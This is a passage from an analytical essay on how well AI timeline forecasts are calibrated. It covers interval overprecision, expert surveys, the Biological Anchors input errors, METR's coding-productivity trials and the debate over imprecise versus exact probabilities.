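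Other professionals, including advertising, petroleum and money managers, have done no better, with 90% and 95% ranges that contained the truth 40–60% of the time. Auditors were an exception. Their 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers. For AI timelines, this suggests that expertise is a good reason to trust a forecaster's median but a weak reason to trust the range around it.

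Moore and Healy distinguish this kind of overconfidence, which psychologists call overprecision, from overrating one's own performance and from believing oneself better than others. Overprecision also appears when nobody asks for a range. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which guessing too high and guessing too low had unequal consequences. People who know they might be far off should shift their guess well towards the less serious mistake, just as travellers leave early for a flight. Participants shifted too little, given how imprecise their knowledge was.

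How people are asked for a range still affects its accuracy. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman concluded in 2004 that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, and that the shortfall varied greatly with the question format. In one experiment, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave both ends together, and 57% when they answered a separate question for each end. In a study quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, asking experts for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and only then for their confidence in the range, raised the share of 80% ranges that contained the truth to 68%.

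These hit rates give a rough idea of how much to widen a forecaster's range. On a bell curve, 57% of the area lies within 0.79 standard deviations of the middle, and 80% lies within 1.28. So if 80% ranges contain the truth only 57% of the time, σ should be 1.28 ÷ 0.79 = 1.62 times as large. The table applies this to Lifland's range for the feedback-loops gap, keeping his median of 6 months.

| How people gave their 80% range | Share that contained the truth | Feedback-loops range after the correction |
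|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 80% | 0.8 to 45 months |
| Range first, confidence afterwards | 68% | 0.45 to 80 months |
| A separate question for each end | 57% | 0.23 to 158 months |
| Both ends together | 39% | about a day to 79 years |

The last row is not a believable forecast, even though Lifland's method of choosing a low end and a high end is closest to the worst format. The participants were guessing established facts, not forecasting, and a forecaster who allows for a 56-fold difference has probably made much of the correction already. The middle rows are a more reasonable guide, and even the smaller correction moves the top of the range from under four years to almost seven.

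People often sense that their ranges are too narrow. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, by Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen, participants gave 90% ranges and later estimated that only about half of them would contain the true value. A forecaster can set a range aside for a day and then estimate how often ranges like it would contain the truth. Haran developed a more thorough method in a dissertation on overprecision. The forecaster divides all possible values into bins and assigns a probability to each, which prevents any outcome from being overlooked. This reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. For a gap length, the bins might be under a month, one to six months, six months to two years, two to ten years, and longer.

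### Training and scoring

Feedback improves calibration quickly, but the improvement does not always transfer to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (*Training for calibration*, 1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the learning came after the first session. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Stone and Opel (*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, 2000) also found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence.

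Training may work by making people less confident in general. When researchers trained intelligence analysts, the analysts' ranges became better calibrated. But the analysts were already underconfident on questions with two possible answers, and training made them more so. The improvements on the two tasks were uncorrelated, so the analysts had not become better at noticing what they knew. A day of such training would probably widen an AI forecaster's ranges usefully, but would not help place their centres.

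Another approach is to find out whose judgement is good and give it more weight. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts give ranges for the unknown quantities and for test questions whose answers the organisers know. The organisers score each expert on how often the truth falls where the expert said it would and on how narrow the ranges are, and weight the experts by these scores. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the result. The weighted combination scored better than a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, mainly because its ranges were narrower, though its calibration was somewhat worse than the simple average's.

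In the 2025 forecast, the three forecasters' totals for the same six gaps differed nearly fourfold, and the method might have settled how much weight each forecaster deserved. The organisers could have asked all three for ranges on benchmark scores, company revenue and AI prices at the end of 2025, and had the answers within nine months. The method's weakness is that skill on the test questions may not carry over to the real one. Someone who predicts prices well does not necessarily know how hard it is for an AI to learn to work without feedback.

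### Splitting a question into parts

Timeline models rest on the idea that people guess parts better than wholes. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this idea in 1994 with 280 participants and 10 problems, comparing direct estimates with estimates built by multiplying several components. Splitting a problem into parts helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure of. For more ordinary quantities, it often made estimates worse.

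Splitting an estimate into parts helps when the errors in the parts cancel out. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and each of three components by a factor of two. If the component errors are unrelated, the product of the components is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If all three err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of eight, which is little better than the direct guess. Splitting seems suited to forecasting when AI will be able to automate coding, because people are extremely unsure of the date. But the same beliefs about AI shape the estimate of every part, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the gaps themselves were strongly correlated. Splitting will therefore probably improve such a forecast less than it improved the estimates in the experiment.

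Another test is whether the exact figures forecasters choose, such as a 45% rather than a 40% chance of superexponential growth, make forecasts more accurate than rounded ones. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, rounded each probability to the nearest of a few categories, such as those that US intelligence agencies use for words like "likely", and rescored the forecasts. Rounding consistently made them less accurate, and the loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions that were about to resolve. These results bear on a doubt that Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) say many people hold, which is whether one can assign a probability to a unique event at all.

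This evidence supports writing down a number instead of a vague word, even for one-off events. It gives less support to a distinction as fine as Lifland's 1.4 months for parallel projects versus 1.7 for specialisation, because the tournament's forecasters answered many questions, learned the results and could update their forecasts as news arrived. No one has shown that the second digit of a gap length is informative.

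### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median forecast and six that had come later. The only badly wrong answer was about the video game Angry Birds, at which the experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people by then.

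Grace repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new panel. By the time Alexander graded this round, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the median forecast and eight before the year to which the experts gave even a 10% chance. AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began, including winning at professional poker, which the panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, while the panel had forecast that those would take four to ten years. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

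Alexander explains the contrast by saying that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would have stayed the same if beliefs had been perfectly stable and moved six years if people had repeated the same waiting time. The 2016 panel may therefore have done well because the waiting times that sounded right in 2016 happened to be right. The same habit could affect a forecaster who picks a gap length because one step feels slightly harder than another.

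The grading of the 2016 forecasts also came too early to test the long-range answers. In 2023, a forecast for the 2060s could be proved wrong only if AI had already reached the predicted milestone. The 2016 panel's median date for AI proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, and the 2022 panel's was 2037. AI has since proved such theorems, so the medians were about 40 and 11 years too late.

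Experts' answers to the biggest question depended heavily on its wording. Grace asked some experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. She asked others about a list of occupations and then when machines could do all of them, and the median was 2138. The questions describe nearly the same event, but the answers were 45 and 122 years away. Going through individual jobs probably brought more obstacles to mind. Listing the abilities that AI lacks may also lead a forecaster to later dates, while extending a trend line may lead to earlier ones. Smaller changes in wording mattered too. Experts asked for the year by which one image-recognition milestone had a 50% chance of being reached answered 2020, while those asked for the probability of reaching it by 2026 answered 50%.

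### Forecasts a year ahead

Forecasters do much better over a year when they have a trend to extend. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures for the end of 2025. 421 people took part, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
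| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

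The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close. Revenue was almost double the forecast, even though this group was unusually optimistic about AI progress. This was partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and even threefold growth from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. The revenue error matters for the 2026 models because one of their three methods uses a guess about future revenue.

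Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much AI can help non-experts, and points to another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, made the same mistake.

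In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Despite their general forecasting skill, the superforecasters underrated AI, and they did worse than the experts on this question.

In August 2026, the *AI 2027* team estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of its scenario's pace. The figure depends on which measures the team included and how it combined them. The team had predicted that coding automation would dominate early 2026, and it considered this a good match. But it had also predicted that China would have merged its AI companies' work by mid-2026, and nothing like that had happened. The largest error was in how much the public would care about AI, the same quantity the 421 forecasters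 had overestimated.

An error of 10–30% in pace is small for a forecast of this kind, and better than most of the record above. The result still calls for caution, because the team chose the measures, did the grading, and had removed some older predictions from the assessment. The measures also mostly track trends already visible in April 2025, so they test the extrapolation more than the guesses about what comes after it. For example, the length of the feedback-loops gap does not affect the score.

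### The input that misled Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report offers the best test so far of guessed inputs in a long-range AI model, because Epoch AI later measured several of them. The report's strangest guesses were about how much computing power an AGI would need, including one that counted all the computation in every animal brain over the course of evolution. Astral Codex Ten found that these guesses did little harm. The highest and lowest offset each other, and the gap between available and required computing power was about twelve orders of magnitude, so a disagreement of one or two orders changed little.

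The main error was in a less conspicuous input, the rate at which better algorithms make computing power more effective. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured about 200%. Mainly because of this underestimate, she and Davidson expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

Her main source was a study of one image-recognition test, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate by judgement, reasoning that progress towards an AI that did not exist yet would be slower because researchers could not work on it directly, as they had on the test. Her argument was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. Progress turned out to be much faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where researchers still had many improvements to find, than on an old and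 easy test.

A simplified calculation separates the two mistakes. If effective computing power grows at a constant rate, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor) years to increase by twelve orders of magnitude.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's choice, 30% from algorithms | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Her main source without the adjustment, 68% | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| Epoch AI's measurement for algorithms, 200% | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
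| Epoch AI's measurements for all inputs | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Her adjustment added about 3.6 years, and her reliance on an unrepresentative test added about 5. The remaining errors were small, but they also made the date later, so the errors did not cancel out. Cotra's own model gave later dates than this because its growth slowed in later decades.

Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She knew this input was the weakest, but the model used a single value for it, so her doubt did not widen the forecast's range. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed this out two years later. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' current median. AGI has not arrived, so the final size of the error is unknown, but the measured inputs already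 show that the range was too narrow at the early end.

### Coding uplift: self-reports against measurements

Forecasters now rely heavily on estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and most of the evidence comes from programmers' own reports. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such reports in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

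Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards estimated a 20% cut. Economists who saw the design had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts had predicted a 38% cut. The developers' estimate afterwards is equivalent to a speed multiplier of about 1.25, compared with a measured multiplier of 0.84.

The trial weakens Kokotajlo's case for trusting the doubling time in staff surveys, which assumes that employees overstate how far uplift exceeds 1, always by the same factor. The reported amount was +0.25 and the real one was −0.16, and no constant factor turns a slowdown into a speedup. The bias may well behave differently when the true uplift is large, but the earliest self-reports are the least trustworthy, and the doubling-time estimate depends on them.

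METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the original trial [38% less to 9% more] and 4% less for new recruits [15% less to 9% more]. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long a single task had taken. Measuring AI's effect against work without it becomes harder as AI improves.

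Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's estimates of their own gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The two can differ because AI lets people do many quick jobs that were not worth doing before. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

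The same survey gives an independent estimate of how fast uplift grows. Respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so the amount above 1 doubled about every 7 months. They expected 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, and Anthropic's staff surveys had suggested 2 to 3.5 months. Workers at a leading AI company may well be speeding up faster than others, but METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, so neither trend has a firm basis.

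The highest figure in use is the fourfold average from the staff survey in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. It compares working with the model to working with no AI. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic's surveys for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and reported that several early claims of major research contributions by the model turned out to be overstated when it investigated them.

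Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what question the staff answered. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The second claim is much stronger, and Redwood Research guesses that the multiplier in that sense is about 1.55.

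Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made another estimate from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time and that AI had not sped up anything else. Under a standard economic model, researchers' overall output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the figure is about 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, as a rough estimate from METR's first trial suggests, the figure falls to 1.8–2.1.

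| Evidence | What it estimates | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Measured speed on chosen tasks | 0.84 |
| METR, second trial, late 2025 | Measured speed, probably too low | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| METR, survey, early 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | One researcher's guess for Anthropic | 1.55 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Research output at Anthropic, from code volume | 2.3 to 2.8 |
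| Anthropic, April 2026 | Self-reported productivity | about 4 |

These are different quantities, which explains part of the spread. Kwa's basic model, for instance, implies that coding alone became 8 times as fast while research output rose 2.8-fold. A forecaster who needs a value for "coding uplift" has to decide which of these the term means. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 4 today puts the arrival of the automated coder about a year earlier than an uplift of 1.55 does.

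Later evidence gives more support to the high figures. Redwood Research estimates the effect of faster staff on AI progress as ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓, where L is how many times faster the staff work. By that formula, the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues estimated in November would mean an L of about 3.7. If L was 1.55 in the spring, L − 1 then doubled roughly every three months. If L grew more slowly, the spring guess was too low. Self-reports were clearly wrong in 2025, but a forecaster who dismissed them all in 2026 might have missed a real acceleration.

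### From tested guesses to untested ones

Much of this evidence comes from settings with plenty of feedback, which timeline forecasters lack. Even if AI had crossed all seven gaps in the 2025 forecast and researchers had measured each one, a good score would be weak evidence of good calibration. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the truth only half the time would still get at least five of the seven right 23% of the time, compared with 85% for a perfectly calibrated one. The evidence would be weaker still because the gaps are correlated, so one wrong belief about AI progress could make all the ranges miss together.

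Past errors have also gone in both directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, as with the mathematics milestones, Cybench and Cotra's algorithms. They have tended to overestimate how fast it changes working life and public opinion, as in METR's first trial and the question about national problems, though revenue was an exception. An automated coder depends on both technical ability and practical usefulness, so anyone who wants to correct a guess about when one will arrive has to decide which pattern applies.

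Accuracy over one year also doesn't show who is right about the next decade. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much the scores mean for real work. Lifland disagrees about what the scores mean with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

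Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters in that survey. By then she had moved her AGI median from the 2050s to 2040 or earlier, so her short-range skill may have come partly from what she had learned since 2020. Forecasters cannot start learning about the gap lengths in this way until AI crosses the first gap and someone measures how long it took.

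## Wide intervals and imprecise probabilities

Until someone measures a gap, a forecaster may have no good reason to choose one median for it over another. Widening the interval does not solve this, because a wide interval still has an exact centre. Some philosophers and forecasters think a forecaster in this position should keep several distributions without choosing between them.

### One distribution or several

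Lifland's range for the feedback-loops gap, 0.8 to 45 months, allows for a lot of uncertainty. But the lognormal distribution behind it has a median of 6 months and gives a 63% chance that the gap is shorter than 10 months. It assigns an equally exact probability to any other range of lengths. If Lifland doubted the median, he could halve the bottom of his range and double the top, but the median would still be 6 months.

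An imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of distributions. Suppose a forecaster has reasons to put the median of this gap between 4 and 9 months, but no reason to prefer any value within that range. They could represent their belief with every lognormal that has a median in that range and the same spread as Lifland's. The chance of a gap shorter than 10 months is then between 53% (the lower probability) and 72% (the upper probability), so the chance of a longer gap is between 28% and 47%.

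The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes such a set as a committee in which each member holds one distribution. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by the usual rules of probability, and the updated distributions form the new set. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book helped establish the term "imprecise probability", distinguished this state of belief from uncertainty about a correct but unknown probability. If a forecaster could say how likely each member was to be right, they could weight the distributions accordingly and average them into one, which would remove the imprecision.

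One argument for using a set of probability distributions is that it can show how much evidence supports a belief. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads about 50 times in 100 tosses and know nothing about another coin, which may be biased. With a single distribution, you would probably give both coins a 50% chance of heads. A set would let you give 50% for the first coin and a range of 0 to 100% for the second.

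Many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If people simply choose the likelier win, no single distribution fits both preferences, because the first means they think red is likelier than blue and the second means they think the opposite. With a set of distributions, the chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds, so someone who avoids unknown odds can make both choices. Some later experiments found this pattern less common than psychologists had thought.

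When a forecaster uses a single flat distribution to express ignorance, the result depends on how they describe the quantity. Suppose they know only that AI time horizons double every 2 to 6 months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the median is 4 months. The same information can be stated as 2 to 6 doublings a year. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the median is 4 doublings a year, or one every 3 months. The philosopher Jacob Chandler uses this kind of conflict to argue that no single distribution can represent suspended judgement.

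### When nothing favours one number

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under severe uncertainty, applied this idea to AI timelines in an exchange with Lifland about the 2025 forecast. Lifland had argued that forecasters need intuitive estimates for several important inputs and should publish their models anyway. DiGiovanni objected to central estimates that are more exact than the evidence justifies, not to modelling or to numbers.

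DiGiovanni gives the example of a modeller who has some reasons to set a median at 40, others to set it at 50, and no good way to weigh them against each other. In that case he would report the whole range from 40 to 50. He would still exclude numbers he had reason to reject. Given a choice between 2030 and 2060 as the median for AGI, for example, he would rule out 2060 because he has an intuition that AI is progressing too fast for it. He trusts this intuition only because it condenses what he has learned from timelines research and from projections of AI progress that seem cautious to him. The same intuition in a newcomer to the subject would not be enough to rule out 2060.

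DiGiovanni's general principle is that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produces them. You can be almost certain that a sandwich will not kill you, because you understand what sandwiches do and have eaten many of them. People who forecast wars and elections also learn how their guesses turned out. People who forecast AGI get little feedback on an unusually complex subject, and well-informed people still disagree about it. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that good results in geopolitical forecasting show that intuition can give precise values for the inputs to a timelines model.

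Another reader thought this amounted to rejecting probabilities for unprecedented events, because a range of probabilities is not a probability and DiGiovanni would not state a median. DiGiovanni replied that he drew no sharp line between precedented and unprecedented events. He thinks the range should widen gradually as an event becomes less like anything people have successfully forecast.

Lifland agreed that nobody could determine the inputs precisely, but thought the forecast was still valuable because it offered a new framework and made the team's reasoning easier to follow. DiGiovanni asked whether Lifland actually held imprecise beliefs and had published exact distributions only as an illustration. DiGiovanni thought this might mislead readers.

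The forecasters gave no reason for setting the correlation between the gaps at 0.7, so this figure is an example of what DiGiovanni's approach would change. If two events have probabilities p and q, and you know nothing about how they are related, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most min(p, q). Each gap has a 50% chance of being shorter than its median, so the chance that both are shorter is anywhere from 0 to 50%. Ruling out a negative correlation raises the bottom of the range to 25%, and choosing 0.7 replaces the range with a single value of about 37%. For the total of Lifland's six directly estimated gaps, a forecaster with no reason to prefer any correlation between zero and perfect would report a range of 25 to 43 months for the median, instead of 30.

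Jesse Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, argues that most people already accept some imprecision, because nobody would say the chance of rain is 0.50496847. He thinks the only question is how imprecise to be in a particular case. A defender of exact probabilities can reply that people drop the later digits because they are useless for any decision about rain, and that this is weak evidence about whether a belief could have an exact value in principle. The example is better evidence of how people report probabilities than of what they should believe.

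### Three forecasters as a range

The table compares two ways of combining the three forecasters' totals for the same six gaps, averaging the three distributions with equal weights and keeping them as a set. Each total is treated as the median of a lognormal distribution whose 80% interval runs from a fifth of the median to five times the median, which is about as wide as the interval for Lifland's simulated total.

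| Time to cross all six gaps | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch | Average | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, in months | 17 | 24.5 | 62 | 29 | 17 to 62 |
| Chance of under 1 year | 39% | 28% | 10% | 26% | 10% to 39% |
| Chance of under 2 years | 61% | 49% | 22% | 44% | 22% to 61% |
| Chance of over 10 years | 6% | 10% | 30% | 15% | 6% to 30% |

*Time is at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Adding every median between 17 and 62 months to the set leaves its ranges unchanged.*

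On average, the forecasters give a 44% chance of crossing the gaps within two years. Readers can compare this figure with other risks, but they can't tell from it that the forecasters disagree about whether crossing is more likely than not. Reporting the set of three forecasts shows this disagreement and that each forecaster gives at least a 22% chance, but it leaves readers without a single figure to plan with.

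The average also depends on how much weight each forecaster gets. Equal weights treat Jurkovic and Lifland as independent, although Jurkovic adopted some of Lifland's estimates and reasoning. Giving FutureSearch half the weight and the other two a quarter each raises the median from 29 months to 36. The set needs no weights, but it is more sensitive to outliers. If a fourth forecaster gave a median of 200 months, the highest median in the set would rise from 62 months to 200, while the median of an equal-weight average would rise from 29 to about 46.

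Averaging can also produce a belief that none of the forecasters holds. Suppose two forecasters agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both happening would be 1/4. But averaging the forecasters' probabilities that both events happen, 1/9 and 4/9, gives 5/18, about 28%. The averages therefore imply a correlation that both forecasters deny. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than any average does.

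Averaging the forecasters' distributions makes it easier to give more weight to the forecasters whose predictions fit the evidence. Suppose 36 months pass at the 2024 pace and AI has still not crossed the gaps. Jurkovic gave this a 28% chance, Lifland 38% and FutureSearch 67%. Updating the average would raise FutureSearch's weight from a third to about 50% and lower Jurkovic's to 21%. If the distributions were kept as a set instead, each forecaster's median would move later, but Jurkovic's distribution would still count as much as before.

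In an extreme case of this problem, a person starts with a range of 0 to 100% for some hypothesis. Under the standard way of updating a set, ordinary evidence leaves that range unchanged. Some philosophers have suggested removing members of the set that gave very low probabilities to what actually happened, but Jurkovic's 28% is too high to justify removal.

### Acting on a range

Suppose a project will be worth 100 if AI crosses the six gaps within two years and nothing otherwise. A funder who uses the average will pay up to 44 for it, while for one who uses the set, its expected value ranges from 22 to 61.

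*A note against the maximality rule* gives a common rule for such cases, which is to prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, the funder should pay if the project costs less than 22 and decline if it costs more than 61. At a cost of 40, the rule favours neither option.

The obvious objection is that the funder still has to do one or the other. DiGiovanni (2026) addresses this in *Cluelessness*, as part of a wider argument about whether anyone can compare actions by all their consequences for everyone. He replies that having to choose does not give you a reason to prefer either option, and that people can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. This is a fair point about reasons, but it would not help a funder choose among fifty such projects on a fixed budget.

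Other rules settle more cases. A cautious funder could choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. If the project costs 40, the funder would decline, because the project could have an expected loss of 18. But under this rule, the committee's most pessimistic member determines every decision.

Levi's rule allows only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set, so it can exclude a hedge that the maximality rule allows. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if AI crosses the gaps within two years, another is worth 100 if it does not, and a hedge is worth 40 either way. Whatever the probability, one of the two plans has an expected value of at least 50, so Levi's rule excludes the hedge. The maximality rule allows it because neither plan beats the hedge across the whole range of 22% to 61%. The first plan's expected value falls to 22 at the low end of the range, and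 the second's falls to 39 at the high end. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use.

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The argument uses two bets offered one after the other. In one version, you lose 10 on the first bet if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and win 15 if it lands tails. On the second bet, you win 15 on heads and lose 10 on tails. If your probability of heads is the whole range from 0 to 100%, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15, so you may refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit of 5.

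With these payoffs, the problem arises for any range that extends below 40% and above 60%, as the forecasters' range of 22% to 61% does. Chandler and others replied that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued that refusing both can be legitimate, and that the stricter rule has strange consequences in other cases.

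Free information can also leave a person with a set of probabilities worse off. Suppose a friend chooses a statement about which you know nothing. On the heads side of a fair coin, the friend writes whichever is true, the statement or its negation, and writes the other on the tails side. The friend hides which side is heads, tosses the coin and tells you that the statement landed face up. The coin has then landed heads only if the statement is true, so your probability of heads, which was exactly 50%, now matches your probability that the statement is true, which is 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

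A bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails was worth 2.5 before you heard the result, but afterwards its expected value could be anywhere from −10 to 15. You might therefore prefer not to hear it. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with exact probabilities, so this cannot happen to them. Defenders of sets of probabilities point out that each committee member responds sensibly to the news, just as people with different opinions about the statement would.

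A greater difficulty for forecasting is that sets of probabilities are hard to score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they report exactly what they believe. Such rules exist for exact probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that no rule that gives a set a single numerical score can be strictly proper. Without a good scoring rule, it is harder to find out whose ranges to trust, and forecasters get less of the feedback that DiGiovanni thinks reliable intuition needs.

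DiGiovanni does not think performance should be the basic standard for beliefs. He objects to exact probabilities because choosing one is arbitrary when the evidence is too ambiguous to favour it. When critics claim exact probabilities lead to better decisions, he answers that their standard of "better" usually assumes exact probabilities already. This answer is stronger for consequences that nobody will ever observe than for AI milestones, whose dates people can eventually compare with the forecasts.

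### Where the range ends

The ends of a range are also guesses. If nothing favours a median of 40 over one of 50, it is hard to see what favours a range of 40 to 50 over one of 38 to 53. A forecaster could use a set of possible ranges, but that set would need limits too. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that it is better to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the Moon, while someone predicting the tides has to include it but can ignore Venus. DiGiovanni admits he has no exact rule for how wide a range should be.

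In the funder's case, an error at one end of a range does less harm than the same error in the average. Raising the average from 44% to 48% changes the answer from "decline" to "pay" for any project that costs between 44 and 48. Raising the top of the range from 61% to 65% changes the answer only from "decline" to "no preference", for projects that cost between 61 and 65. But a range has two ends that could be wrong, and it gives the funder no answer for any cost between them.

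### An exact number and its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis (2020) recommends giving an exact best guess and saying how easily evidence would move it. He calls this the guess's resilience, an idea the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in 1977. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 percentage points. Or they might give a 95% interval for what a group of superforecasters would say, such as 0 to 45%.

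The two coins show how resilience can express the amount of evidence without a set of probabilities. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. For the coin you know nothing about, seeing one head raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%. For the coin that has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. Both estimates start at 50%, but the second is far more resilient. Resilience does not explain why someone would rather bet on the familiar coin, since the two bets have the same expected value. But a reader can use it to judge how far a forecast might move.

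Lewis opposes rounding uncertain numbers, and the tournament evidence on rounded forecasts supports him. Changing 12% to 10% introduces an error of one sixth, which carries through every later calculation. He also thinks small differences can contain information. A forecaster who wavers between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% can say 12%. DiGiovanni's modeller, by contrast, does not lean towards 40 or 50, and could not explain why 45, though convenient, is a better estimate than 43. If a decision depends on the difference, Lewis would have the forecaster study the number further where possible and otherwise use the best guess.

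Readers can check a statement of resilience without waiting for the event. Lifland's median for the automated coder moved from mid-2032 in December 2025 to January 2030 in August 2026, a change of two and a half years. If he had written in December that he expected it to move by about two years within eight months, readers could have compared that with the actual change. The forecaster has to say which evidence they mean, because eight months of new evidence may move their estimate by a different amount than another week of thought would.

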